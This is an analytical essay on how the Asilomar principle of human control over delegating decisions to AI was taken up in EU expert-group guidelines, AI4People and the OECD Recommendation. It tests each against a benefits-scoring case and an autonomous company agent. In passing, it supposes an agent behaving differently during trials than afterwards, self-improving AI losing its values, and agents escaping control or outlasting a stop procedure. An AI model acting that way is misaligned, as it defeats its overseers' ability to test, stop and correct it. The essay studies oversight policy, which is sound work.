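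Yampolskiy thought that people had in many ways already surrendered control. He said that AI made over 85% of all stock trades and ran power plants, electric grids and traffic lights. People, he said, are too slow and can follow too few variables to control such processes meaningfully. In his view, people accept this as long as the machines make the decisions people would make with enough intelligence, data and time. They want to intervene only where those decisions would differ, and working out where that happens is the unsolved problem of value alignment.

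"Surrendered" seems too strong for most of these examples. Nobody can approve each automated trade, but regulators could presumably still restrict automated trading as a whole. Case A does not fit his description, because the official has time to read a file if the office allows it. Case B fits better, since the agent may act faster than anyone can follow, although the company can still end the session. He expected reliance on machines to keep growing, and this matters more than the speed of any one decision. A company that has dismissed the staff who used to manage its computers can still stop the agent, but it may be unwilling to accept the consequences.

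Lin was the least troubled by delegation itself. He thought that whether people need meaningful control depends on the decision. He worried that without human control, it may be unclear who is responsible. If a driver swerves by reflex into another car, people regard it as an accident, but the same swerve by a self-driving car looks premeditated because somebody programmed or trained the car.

### Delegating to a system much smarter than people

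Susan Schneider, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, doubted that people could make an informed choice to delegate to superintelligent AI. In Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), she said that it was already difficult to understand why some systems make the decisions they do. Traditional methods of verification seem to fail for a system vastly smarter than people, partly because it could keep rewriting its own code. She was not sure that kill switches or isolating the system would work, but thought them better than nothing. She suggested that people with enhanced brains could deal with the system on everyone else's behalf, though this seems to shift the problem of trust to the enhanced people.

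Her worry has little force in case A, because auditors can compare scores with outcomes over thousands of files. Poland's audit office found the pattern in the job-centre profiles without needing to be cleverer than the formula. In case B the company can test the agent on harmless tasks and read its logs, but this is good evidence only if the agent behaves the same way during the trial as afterwards and the staff understand the logs. The more capable the agent, the less safely the company can assume either condition holds.

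If Schneider is right, or if Yampolskiy is right that people will lose all control over superintelligent systems, then people could not enforce any terms they set on how to delegate. The important word in principle 16 would then be "whether", because people would have to refuse to delegate while they still could. Read this way, the principle bears most directly on loss of control.

The principle is poorly suited to that job. Schneider expected market forces to keep pushing companies towards more intelligent machines, so a company that refuses may lose business to one that does not. An effective refusal would have to be collective, and principle 16 does not specify who could make one. Bartosch and colleagues found a similar gap in principle 19, which warns against assuming limits on what AI can do but does not restrict what people may build. They wanted states to agree on red lines in advance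 and enforce them.

### Critics who asked which humans would choose

Bill Hibbard, who writes on the safety and ethics of AI, refused to sign the principles. He had taken part in the Puerto Rico meeting, but the institute did not invite him to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), dated 1 February, he objected that the principles require transparency only about harm caused by AI and about its use in court. He wanted everyone to know the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems, because he expected many of their actions to be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. Otherwise, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and to resolve their ambiguities reasonably.

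He expected two objections to publishing how AI works. The first was that it might help bad actors, but he thought that they mainly lacked data and that governments could detect them by the computing power and electricity they use. The second was that companies and countries would lose a competitive advantage, which he considered worth accepting given the stakes.

Hibbard did not discuss principle 16, but his objection applies especially strongly to it. If a handful of executives secretly delegate decisions that affect millions of people, humans have still chosen how and whether to delegate. In case A, a claimant who does not know that a score exists has no part in the choice to use one. In case B, the freelancers and suppliers may not know that they are dealing with an agent.

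Garbowski thought the principles were a good starting point but not enough without clearer definitions, strict regulation and independent institutions to check the results. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan later called for critical scrutiny of the principles because so many of the signatories were wealthy and powerful. Bartosch and colleagues asked who has the right to define the principles' many undefined terms, and whether voluntary agreements among researchers could control AI without the formal participation of democratic institutions.

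They also asked who could guarantee that a strong AI would not override people's rules faster than people could react. Principle 16 depends on an answer, because a choice about how to delegate has an effect only if the system keeps to the terms. This is trivial in case A, since a formula can only produce scores. The company in case B has to establish that the agent will keep to each limit it sets, and the more the agent can do, the more ways it has around a limit.

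## 2018: the wording enters European ethics documents

Fourteen months after the Asilomar conference, wording very close to principle 16 appeared in an official European publication, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). The statement, dated 9 March, proposes nine ethical principles. The group's 15 members advise the European Commission independently, and their statements do not represent the Commission's position. However, also on 9 March, the European Commission (2018) invited applications for what became the High-Level Expert Group on AI and announced that the experts' ethics guidelines would build on the statement.

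Under the group's principle of autonomy, technologies must honour people's ability to "choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions and actions to them". In Asilomar's version, humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The group added "when" and "actions", and the second addition covers the agent in case B, since that agent mostly changes files and settings. The group left out Asilomar's phrase about human-chosen objectives, but wrote elsewhere that people should determine which final goals are worth pursuing and cannot leave this to machines, however powerful.

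The next sentence of the principle requires systems to be transparent and predictable, because otherwise users could not intervene in them or terminate them when they thought this morally required. Principle 16 had left this out. In two sentences, the group covered the power to refuse delegation, to correct a system and to shut it down.

The group did not explain how predictable a system has to be. The scoring formula in case A easily meets the requirement, since the same data always produce the same score. In case B, the company uses an agent because nobody can list the necessary steps beforehand. A strict reader could conclude that the company is not allowed to use the agent.

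### Did the group take the phrase from Asilomar?

The members knew the Asilomar principles. Three pages before their own list, they credited the Asilomar principles to "one of the leading initiatives" for responsible AI and noted that most signatories were scientists, AI researchers and people from industry. But they cited no source for the autonomy principle, and they wrote that they had based all nine of their principles on the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

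The treaties and the Charter are unlikely sources for a phrase about delegating decisions to machines. The nearest European rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions but does not mention choosing to delegate a decision. The group most probably adapted principle 16, though both texts could have drawn on one of the earlier lists that the Asilomar organisers compiled.

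The part about intervening and terminating may come from a different source. The group cited the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which is probably the kill-switch proposal that Garbowski mentioned in 2017.

The group based the principle that Asilomar had titled "Human Control" on personal freedom, whereas Asilomar had given no reason for it. In philosophy, autonomy is a person's capacity to set their own norms and choose their own goals. The group argued that only human beings have this capacity, so it considered "autonomous" a misnomer for a machine and put the word in quotation marks. On this view, people need control over systems that might interfere with their living by their own norms.

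### Meaningful human control as a condition of responsibility

The group saw a broad consensus, in the debates on lethal weapons and self-driving cars, that "meaningful human control" is essential for moral responsibility. It explained that the phrase means humans rather than computers should ultimately remain in control and therefore be morally responsible.

The statement's rapporteur was Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), published nine days earlier, gave an almost identical definition, but only for decisions about military operations. The group removed that limit but did not adopt the two conditions that the philosophers proposed to make the phrase precise. Under their "tracking" condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who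 design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. Under their "tracing" condition, its outcomes must always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

Without these conditions, the group's version mainly identifies who should answer for a system and gives engineers little help in building one that people can stop. The phrase appears only in the introductory discussion and in none of the nine principles, so anyone who copied just the list would have included the sentence on delegation but not the phrase.

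In the background chapter, the group also observed that Google was developing AI that allegedly builds AI better and faster than people can, and that many systems enter the world unsupervised and may act in ways their designers or owners did not foresee. None of its principles covers self-improving systems. Under the safety principle, developers should test systems strictly before release, and the responsibility principle is precautionary because people might misuse them.

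The group was clearer than Asilomar about who should choose. It said that users should be able to terminate a system and that democratic debate should settle the key decisions on regulating AI. Its principle of human dignity also applies to people like the claimant in case A, because it limits how algorithms may classify people, especially without their knowledge.

### How AI4People reduced 47 principles to five

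Eight months later, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls et al., 2018) placed principle 16 in a new scheme. AI4People was an initiative of Atomium, the European Institute for Science, Media and Democracy, and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired its 12-member scientific committee. To advise European policymakers, the committee combined existing lists of principles instead of writing another.

The committee first selected six documents: the Asilomar principles, a draft declaration from the University of Montreal, *Ethically Aligned Design* from the engineers' association IEEE, the European Group's statement, a UK House of Lords committee report, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, academics and civil society groups. Floridi and Cowls later explained in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019) that a document had to be less than three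 years old, deal with AI's effect on society as a whole, and come from a reputable organisation of at least national scope that involved many kinds of stakeholder.

The committee took 47 principles from these documents. Eighteen came from Asilomar, more than from any other document, even though the committee left out Asilomar's five "research issues" because they concerned the practicalities of developing AI in academia and industry. One of these, principle 5, is that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety.

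The committee then compared the 47 principles with the four that bioethicists commonly use: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. It found that the four fitted surprisingly well but did not cover everything, so it added "explicability", which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. It finished with 20 recommendations.

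Asilomar's own headings did not survive this process:

| Asilomar principle | Asilomar's heading | Heading in AI4People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 and 15, Shared Benefit and Shared Prosperity | Ethics and Values | Justice |
| 16, Human Control | Ethics and Values | Autonomy |
| 18, AI Arms Race | Ethics and Values | Non-maleficence |
| 19, Capability Caution | Longer-term Issues | Non-maleficence |
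| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Longer-term Issues | Non-maleficence |
| 23, Common Good | Longer-term Issues | Beneficence |

Floridi and colleagues called the overlap between the six documents "impressive and reassuring". It is less impressive if some documents borrowed from others, as the European Group probably did from Asilomar, because the same idea then counts twice. The headings are also so broad that almost any sensible principle would fit one. Floridi and Cowls advised caution because all six documents came either from initiatives with global scope or from Western liberal democracies. They also noted that similar terms for the principles often mean different things.

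On autonomy, the committee quoted the European Group about people's freedom to set their own standards and the Asilomar principles about delegating decisions. A European document thus took the idea of choosing whether to delegate from Asilomar's principle 16 and credited it.

### Patients and "humans"

Floridi and colleagues introduced autonomy as a patient's right to decide which treatment to receive. A doctor may recommend an operation and a ministry may pay for it, but the patient who would undergo it has the final right to refuse. Principle 16 gives the choice to "humans", whom Greene took to include the companies that make AI as well as their customers.

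The two ideas lead to different conclusions in case A. If the claimant is like a patient, the claimant should be able to refuse the scoring. But the benefits office adopted the system, and the claimant only experiences the result. An office that introduced scoring after long deliberation has complied with principle 16, yet it resembles a hospital that consents to surgery on the patient's behalf.

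The committee saw part of this difficulty. It noted that patients usually lose their autonomy involuntarily, when they lack the mental capacity to decide, whereas people who adopt AI willingly give up some of their power to decide. This is true of the office but not of the claimant. Later in the paper, the committee asked whether humans are the patient who receives the AI "treatment" or the doctor who prescribes it. It answered that they could be either, since a small fraction of humanity designs systems that affect nearly everyone else. It discussed this unequal power to decide under the principle of justice, so its account of autonomy did not make clear who chooses.

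Later writers questioned the medical comparison. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) contrasts medicine, where the four principles give people a common language for individual clinical decisions, with AI ethics, where the aim seems to be to build values into design and governance. Unlike a doctor, who can ask the patient, a designer may never meet the people the system will affect. According to a footnote in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), the medical principle concerns personal autonomy and guards against paternalism, while the AI debate concerns human autonomy as software becomes more autonomous.

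This matters for loss of control because a patient's refusal protects only that patient, so a right to refuse cannot deal with a system that endangers everyone. If the company in case B refuses to use an agent, it avoids that agent's mistakes on its own computers, but it is still exposed to agents that other companies run, which could cause harm far outside those companies.

### The decide-to-delegate model

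Floridi and colleagues used the documents on autonomy to derive what they called "meta-autonomy" or a "decide-to-delegate" model. Under this model, people should always keep the power to decide which decisions to take, and may give up a choice for overriding reasons, such as efficacy. Any delegation should remain "overridable in principle", so that people can take the decision back, as a pilot does by turning off the autopilot.

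This settles whether people can make the choice more than once, which principle 16 left open. The committee also wanted designers to restrict the autonomy of machines and make it reversible. Its autonomy principle is therefore broader than patient autonomy, which places no requirements on the treatment itself.

Five months earlier, Cowls and Floridi's *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework* had used a weaker formula, "decide-or-delegate", which allowed people to give up a choice where "other interests such as efficiency" outweighed the loss of control. Under this June wording, the company in case B could justify its agent by the money it saves, whereas the November wording would require an overriding reason, such as the agent doing the work better than people do. Neither version specifies who judges whether the reason is good enough.

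The committee's phrase "loss of control over decision-making" refers to control that people give up in exchange for a benefit, as when a passenger lets a driver choose the route, not to losing the ability to direct or stop a system. The demand for overridability should prevent that second kind of loss, but "in principle" weakens it. In case B, ending the agent's session overrides the delegation but does not recall an email or restore a deleted backup. Similarly, in the autopilot example, a pilot who has lost the skill to fly can still turn the autopilot off, but this no longer helps much. Elsewhere in the same paper, the committee warned that aviation could become dangerously vulnerable to AI malfunctions if people lose their skills.

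The committee's second recommendation retains the "whether" in principle 16. It calls for an assessment of which tasks and decisions people should not delegate to AI at all, with government, industry and civil society discussing the question and taking account of existing law and public opinion. The Asilomar principles had not proposed any procedure for refusing to delegate. The committee also wanted refusals to have good grounds, since it feared that misplaced concern or heavy-handed regulation would lead societies to use AI too little.

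A list of forbidden tasks would suit case A, where a legislature could decide that software must never reject a benefits claim. It would suit case B less well because of the difficulty Greene saw in open-ended tasks.

### Did the sorting separate control from capability?

Under the new headings, principle 16 sat apart from the warnings about self-improving systems. Someone writing a rule on human autonomy could use the passage on delegation without reading the requirement for "strict safety and control measures" in principle 22. The committee also softened two of Asilomar's longer-term principles. Principle 23 restricts the purposes for which anyone may develop superintelligence, but the committee cited only its title, "common good". It paraphrased principle 19, on not assuming upper limits to AI's capabilities, as a need for "caution" around those limits and listed it among warnings about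 misuse. This obscures the point that AI might become far more capable than people expect.

Asilomar, however, had already placed principles 16 and 22 under different headings, so the committee did not split a single principle on controlling powerful AI. The committee brought the subjects closer together in one respect, by removing the label "longer-term" and listing recursive self-improvement beside privacy as a harm to avoid now.

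Floridi and colleagues also recognised that the two headings were connected. Under non-maleficence, they asked whether people should guard against "Frankenstein or his monster", meaning the developers or the technology, and wrote that questions of control became harder under autonomy. The 2019 version went further and made autonomy central to the problem. In an earlier chapter on opportunities and risks, the committee described how people might gradually lose control as they delegate important tasks and become less able to monitor the systems and correct errors. The harms could then accumulate and become entrenched as people delegate more.

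Floridi and Cowls worried about "principle proliferation". Lists that agreed would be redundant, while lists that disagreed would cause confusion and let organisations pick the principles they liked best. Either way, sorting through them could delay laws and standards. They chose bioethics because they thought it the branch of applied ethics most like digital ethics, since both deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. They seem to have sorted the principles to make them clearer, and nothing in their stated reasons suggests that they meant to play down the danger from very capable systems.

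The material on capable systems did not carry over into the 20 recommendations, none of which mentions self-improving AI or catastrophic risk. The committee did propose an EU agency, modeled on the European Medicines Agency, to evaluate AI products and monitor them after release. Such a body could in theory have examined dangerous capabilities, but the recommendations concentrate on matters such as explanations, audits, compensation and research funding. They include a proposal to decide which tasks to keep from AI, but don't address what to do about a system that goes beyond its assigned tasks.

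Floridi was also a member of the Commission's expert group, which published the first draft of its guidelines three weeks after the AI4People paper appeared.

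## 2018–2019: the EU expert group's ethics guidelines

The Commission's expert group started from the European Group's statement, including its sentence on choosing whether, when and how to delegate. A representative of the European Group presented the statement at the expert group's first meeting in June 2018, according to Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the expert group, describes its main task as working out what AI developers and users should do to respect principles that others had already listed. The 52 members published a draft on 18 December 2018, collected comments for six weeks and presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019.

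### Where Asilomar appears in the draft

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) mentions Asilomar by name once, in a footnote. The group explained that AI4People had sorted many existing principles under five headings, and the footnote lists the six documents AI4People used, with the Asilomar principles first. The group adopted all five headings.

Several members knew this material at first hand. The draft names the AI4People paper's 13 authors, four of whom also sat on the expert group: Luciano Floridi, Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, Raja Chatila of the Sorbonne and the IEEE's ethics initiative, and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Jaan Tallinn, whom the official list of members identifies only by his investment firm, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Rossi was on its scientific advisory board. If the group left out something from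 Asilomar, it was unlikely to be because its members didn't know the principles.

Even so, the group did not adopt AI4People's decide-to-delegate model. It defined autonomy as "freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems". It mentioned delegation only in a passage on personalised services, observing that people are "increasingly willing and expected to delegate decisions and actions to machines", such as search engines and navigation systems. The group wanted such systems to support the user's own preferences and to limit how far they intervene. Principle 16 was about people choosing whether to delegate a decision, but here the group described people who already do so and expected designers to keep the results within bounds.

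### Rights to decide, know, opt out and withdraw

The group derived autonomy from human dignity, arguing that because every person has inherent worth, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which in practice requires informed consent. Consumers and users of AI systems should therefore have the right to decide whether to be subject to AI decision-making, to know that they are interacting with AI, to opt out and to withdraw.

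This is the kind of autonomy a patient has. The claimant in case A is neither a consumer nor a user in the ordinary sense, but the group also wrote that citizens should know about any automated treatment of their data by government bodies and should systematically have the chance to opt out. The claimant could then refuse the scoring, and an official would have to assess the claim without it. The right to decide covered "direct or indirect" AI decision-making, so it would apply even though an official signs the final decision.

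A footnote extended the idea to employees, who should be able to decide, individually and collectively, how AI systems operate at their workplace. This right would have given the clerks in Poland's job centres a say in the profiling system, where they had none.

A general right to opt out would be hard to honour, however, because people who submit false claims would be among the first to opt out of fraud detection, which the group gave as an example of desirable automatic identification. The draft was also inconsistent about scoring. In one passage, citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". In another, scoring in a limited area of life is acceptable if the procedure is fully transparent and, ideally, people can opt out. The office in case A might have to scrap its software under the first passage but could keep it under the second.

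These rights would achieve little in case B. A supplier could refuse to deal with the agent, but nobody can use a personal opt-out to stop it from deleting the company's backups.

### How the final text fell back on Article 22

The final text has seven requirements, down from ten in the draft. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the official page for the guidelines, lists "human agency and oversight" first. This requirement merges two from the draft, one on respecting human autonomy and the other on governing the autonomy of machines.

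The four rights no longer appear together. The right to know became part of the transparency requirement, under which people must be aware that they are interacting with an AI system. The right to opt out was reduced to an option to deal with a human where fundamental rights call for it. Under human agency, the group called another right "key", the right under Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a web page, reproduces the passage.

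Under the December draft, the claimant in case A could have refused a score that merely influenced the official, but under the April version the "key" right applies only if the official's involvement is token. When the group brought Article 22 into the guidelines, it also brought in the old dispute over how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated, which it did not try to settle.

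The group gave the claimant nothing new by repeating Article 22, which already applied to the office. The December wording would at least have set a standard above the law for offices that wanted to meet one. One could still defend the narrower version because a claimant can enforce Article 22 in court, whereas nobody could have enforced an ethical right to opt out. *Algorithmic accountability*, by Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a representative on the expert group, criticised the group for assuming that ethics is best placed to fill the gaps when law lags behind technology. On automated decisions, the group did the reverse and used existing law to fill a gap in its ethics.

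The EU's language had more than one possible source. The expert group had access to the Asilomar wording through both AI4People and the European Group, and the rule it put at the centre of human agency goes back to the French act of 1978.

### From governing autonomous systems to overseeing them

The draft's fourth requirement was called "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)". Autonomy here referred to the machine's autonomy. The group wrote that the more autonomy people give a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. A footnote sorted systems into five levels of autonomy. At the fourth, which the group called operational autonomy, a system is given goals and can set its own actions or plans, as the agent in case B does. The group added that a system must continue to behave as intended when "feedback signals become sparser", meaning that it receives fewer indications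 of whether it is doing the right thing. This happens when an agent works for hours on an open-ended task.

The draft's oversight requirement also covered AI that only recommends a decision to a person. It said that someone who uses an AI system at work should be allowed to deviate from its recommendation, and that people should intervene more, or earlier, when the system has a greater effect on society. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* questioned whether the guidelines covered statistical models that only assist a human decision-maker, because the group defined AI as systems that act in the physical or digital world, and such models do not act in that sense. The group seems to have meant to cover them, since the oversight requirement mentions AI that suggests decisions as well as AI that takes them.

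In the final text, the group described oversight through three approaches:

| Approach | What people can do | In case A | In case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-in-the-loop | Intervene in every decision cycle of the system | An official checks each score before deciding | An employee approves each command |
| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene while designing the system, and monitor it in operation | Managers help design the scoring and watch the results | Staff set up the agent and follow its logs |
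| Human-in-command | Oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical impact, and decide when and how to use it | The head of the office decides which claims to score, if any | The company decides which tasks to give the agent, if any |

The group conceded that keeping a human in the loop is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", although people who call for human control often mean this arrangement. In case B, for example, there are too many small commands for anyone to approve. But the group gave no test for identifying such cases. An office that wants to save on staff could cite the remark to justify leaving humans out of the loop in a claims system as easily as a company could for an agent.

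A weakness of the human-on-the-loop definition is that it mentions intervention during design and monitoring during operation, but not intervention during operation. Under a literal reading, staff in case B could satisfy it just by watching the agent delete files. The group presumably meant that people who monitor a system can also intervene, since monitoring would otherwise be pointless, but this is not in the definition.

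Human-in-command comes closest to principle 16. The group explained that it can include deciding not to use an AI system in a particular situation, settling how much discretion people keep, and making sure they can override the system. So the EU guidelines kept the choice of whether to delegate from Asilomar's principle, at least in substance. The label probably has another origin. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, had called for a human-in-command approach in an opinion of May 2017, and the opinion's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, later joined the expert group.

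The surviving choice has three weaknesses. The group offered the three approaches as examples joined by "or", so an organisation can put a person in the loop and never ask whether it should be using the system. The people in command are those who run the system, so in case A the head of the office can decide against scoring but the claimant cannot. The group's definition also sets out who should have power over a system but assumes that this power will still work when someone tries to use it.

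The group also changed its rule on how strict safeguards should be. In the December draft, they increase with the system's autonomy, while in the final April text they increase as people become less able to oversee it. The two rules often give the same result, because highly autonomous systems are hard to oversee. They give different results when an organisation wrongly believes that its oversight is good. Under the December rule, the company in case B would need extensive testing because its agent plans its own actions, but under the April rule it could argue that it needs less because somebody is watching the logs.

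### The paragraph on longer-term concerns

The draft's chapter on rights and principles closes with five "critical concerns", and the group admitted that its members had not agreed on how serious the concerns were. The last subsection, 5.5, covers "potential longer-term concerns". The group called it "highly controversial" and asked the public for views.

The group wrote that all current AI works only in specific domains and needs skilled people to specify its targets. It then gave three examples of what might come later: AI with conscious experience, AI that forms its own moral judgements and acts on them, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. It accepted that these seemed to belong to the very distant future and that discussing them was speculative. It included them anyway, arguing that a very unlikely event can still deserve attention if the harm would be very great,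 so it makes sense to devote some resources to reducing the uncertainty.

In a footnote, the expert group explained how self-improving general AI could go wrong. Such a system could build a more powerful successor, which could build another. Even if its designers had carefully given it human values, the system might lose them, because nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same through such a complex process. The group concluded that research in this area should follow safety conditions and an ethics of risk. Asilomar's principle 22 had asked for strict safety and control measures on systems of this kind without explaining why they were dangerous. The expert group explained the danger better but proposed a weaker remedy, since it did not ask that people keep the ability to stop such a system.

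Putting the three examples together was probably a mistake. Whether a machine can suffer and whether it can be a moral agent are difficult philosophical questions, and neither has much to do with whether people can switch it off. A reader who found artificial consciousness far-fetched could easily dismiss the footnote on losing alignment as equally far-fetched. The footnote also excluded current systems and systems that learn gradually from experience, so it does not cover an agent like the one in case B, which does not redesign itself. Yet such an agent could escape a company's control without being conscious, moral or self-improving. The draft treated that agent as a matter of testing and governance, and raised the concern about systems abandoning their makers' intentions only for a type of AI that nobody had built.

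More than 500 commenters responded to the online consultation, and the group also met representatives of the member states in January 2019. Many topics drew contradictory comments, and some commenters found the draft's tone too negative while others found it too optimistic. Smuha calls the inclusion of general AI and artificial moral agents the most blatant example of contradictory comments. Commenters were divided on it in the same way as the group's members, so the consultation gave neither side clear outside support. Because the respondents chose to take part, the responses are not a measure of how common either view was.

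In the final text, the critical concerns moved from the chapter on principles to the last section, after the assessment list, where they follow a set of examples of AI's benefits. The group treated them as follows:

| Concern | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying people | Assume by default that people have not consented | Kept, with tracking added to the title |
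| Covert AI systems | People must always know whether they are dealing with a machine | Kept |
| Citizen scoring | Scoring "without consent in deviation of" fundamental rights | Scoring "in violation of" fundamental rights |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Concern about weapons without meaningful human control | Kept |
| Longer-term concerns | A paragraph with three examples and a call to invest in understanding them | A shorter paragraph that calls for regular assessment, with the examples in a footnote |
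| Self-improving AI losing its alignment | Explained in a footnote | Cut |

The heading on citizen scoring no longer mentions consent. It now covers only scoring that violates fundamental rights, which is already unlawful. Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers, reported that the group still wanted any citizen scoring system to be transparent and fair, and people to be able to challenge it.

According to the remaining footnote on longer-term concerns, some members thought that general AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents or superintelligence could be examples, but many others thought these unrealistic. The guidelines therefore still acknowledge that there may be longer-term dangers, but they no longer explain how people could lose control of a carefully built system.

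### Who wanted the changes

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was the most outspoken of the members who regretted the outcome. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament three weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) complained that the guidelines were strongly dominated by industry and no longer had any non-negotiable "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out.

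The fullest account is Klöver and Fanta's article *No red lines*, which is based on interviews with members. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define red lines. They held workshops and proposed several, among them research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI that conceals that it is AI. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed from the entire document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC particularly blamed Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby group DigitalEurope, who declined to comment. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 of the 52 members as representatives of companies or their associations and four as experts in ethics.

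These four proposals correspond to the first four critical concerns in the December draft, which does not use the term "red lines". The proposed bans had already become concerns by the time the public first saw a text, so much of the argument Metzinger describes must have taken place earlier. His claim that nothing in the final guidelines is non-negotiable is a little too strong, because the group did write that some situations allow no ethically acceptable trade-off and that nobody may weigh human dignity against other interests. But it did not tie these statements to any particular use of AI, as a red line would have.

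Klöver and Fanta do not list loss of control among the red lines. They report that Dignum and Floridi, two academics who had worked on AI4People, threatened to withdraw from the group if the section on longer-term concerns stayed in. The article does not quote either of them or give their reasons, and it does not report where Tallinn or Rossi stood. If the account is right, industry pressure explains what happened to the red lines much better than what happened to the passage on self-improving AI.

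The distinction between academics and industry is imperfect. EUobserver reported that Floridi, like many of the experts who advised the EU, had extensive funding ties to large technology companies. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that Access Now, which says it argued for red lines and regulation inside the group, also receives money from technology companies. Neither report links the funding to anyone's opinion about general AI.

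Leaving the passage out was defensible. The guidelines were meant for people who build or use AI, and the developer of a system that scores benefits claims can do nothing about self-improving general AI. Metzinger conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, but he thought people should not ignore such risks. To make the passage useful, the group would have had to connect it to something practitioners could do, such as limiting what an autonomous system may change without approval. Neither side seems to have proposed that.

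Klöver and Fanta wrote that the longer-term section had disappeared except for the footnote, but a short paragraph also remained. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final guidelines. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from April 2019, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his verdict that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". The draft had listed planned case studies on healthcare, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement.

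Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject, though he called them a compromise of which he was not proud. In the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy. His objection matters because, if people are to trust the organisation that runs a system, they need facts about that organisation, such as whether it would stop a profitable system when something goes wrong.

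### The assessment list of 2020

The draft had listed questions for organisations to ask themselves. Under "Governing AI autonomy", they were to ask whether people could take control at each stage if needed, in what ways the system did not rely on human oversight, and whether there was a "stop button" for AI that learns by itself or makes decisions autonomously.

The final guidelines contained a revised list, which organisations tried out between June and December 2019. The Commission gathered their responses through a survey, in-depth interviews and an online forum. In July 2020 the expert group published the finished version, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. It is a voluntary self-assessment for developers and users of AI, with a web tool.

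The questions in its section on oversight cover whether an organisation's system is self-learning or autonomous, whether a human in the loop, on the loop or in command oversees it, and whether the people overseeing it have had specific training. They also cover whether the organisation can detect and respond to undesirable effects, whether there is a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, and whether the organisation has taken special oversight measures if the system is self-learning or autonomous.

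These questions preserved some of what the guidelines had lost. They apply to systems that organisations were already using, and an organisation can answer them without believing in superintelligence. They also cover the power to stop a system, which the draft's footnote on self-improving AI had not mentioned.

The answers are easy in case A, but in case B they depend on what "abort" means. The April 2019 version of the list had included the question the company most needs to answer, which is whether the stop procedure ends the whole process, ends part of it, or hands control to a person. The company could truthfully report that it has a stop procedure because it can end the agent's session, even if jobs the agent had scheduled would still run.

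## The OECD's human determination of 2019 and its revision in 2024

An OECD committee approved the draft Recommendation on AI on 14 and 15 March 2019, about three weeks before the EU's expert group presented the final text of its guidelines, and ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May. The EU guidelines described three approaches to overseeing a system, whereas the Recommendation referred only to "capacity for human determination". In 2024 governments replaced "determination" with "agency and oversight", the words the EU experts had used, and added a clause on overriding and retiring systems that behave in undesired ways.

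### The experts who prepared the 2019 text

The OECD committee decided in May 2018 to form a group of experts. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. The OECD lists 55 members, 33 of whom belonged to national delegations or worked for the European Commission. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired the group. Business had four seats through its advisory body to the OECD, and trade unions had two. Other members included Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Konstantinos Karachalios of the IEEE, Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind. Nobody on the list represented the Future of Life Institute.

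Governments had the majority in the OECD's group, whereas company representatives held about half the seats in the EU's. Governments would later have to adhere to the result, which is a reason to expect wording that commits nobody to much.

Two subgroups worked on what AI is and on the lifecycle of an AI system, from design to retirement. The OECD likewise describes the group's published deliberations, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, as a common understanding of an AI system and a framework for its lifecycle. That description does not mention human control, but the lifecycle touches on it at one point, because under the Recommendation's definition the decision to retire a system may come at any time while it is in operation.

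### How weak the link to Asilomar is

No document from the OECD's work in 2018 and 2019 shows that "human determination" came from Asilomar. The most useful source is *Public policy considerations* (2019), a chapter of the OECD's report on AI in society that supports the OECD's principles. Its more than 100 references include neither the Asilomar principles nor any publication of the Future of Life Institute. A mention in another chapter would show that OECD staff knew the Asilomar list, but not that they took the phrase from it.

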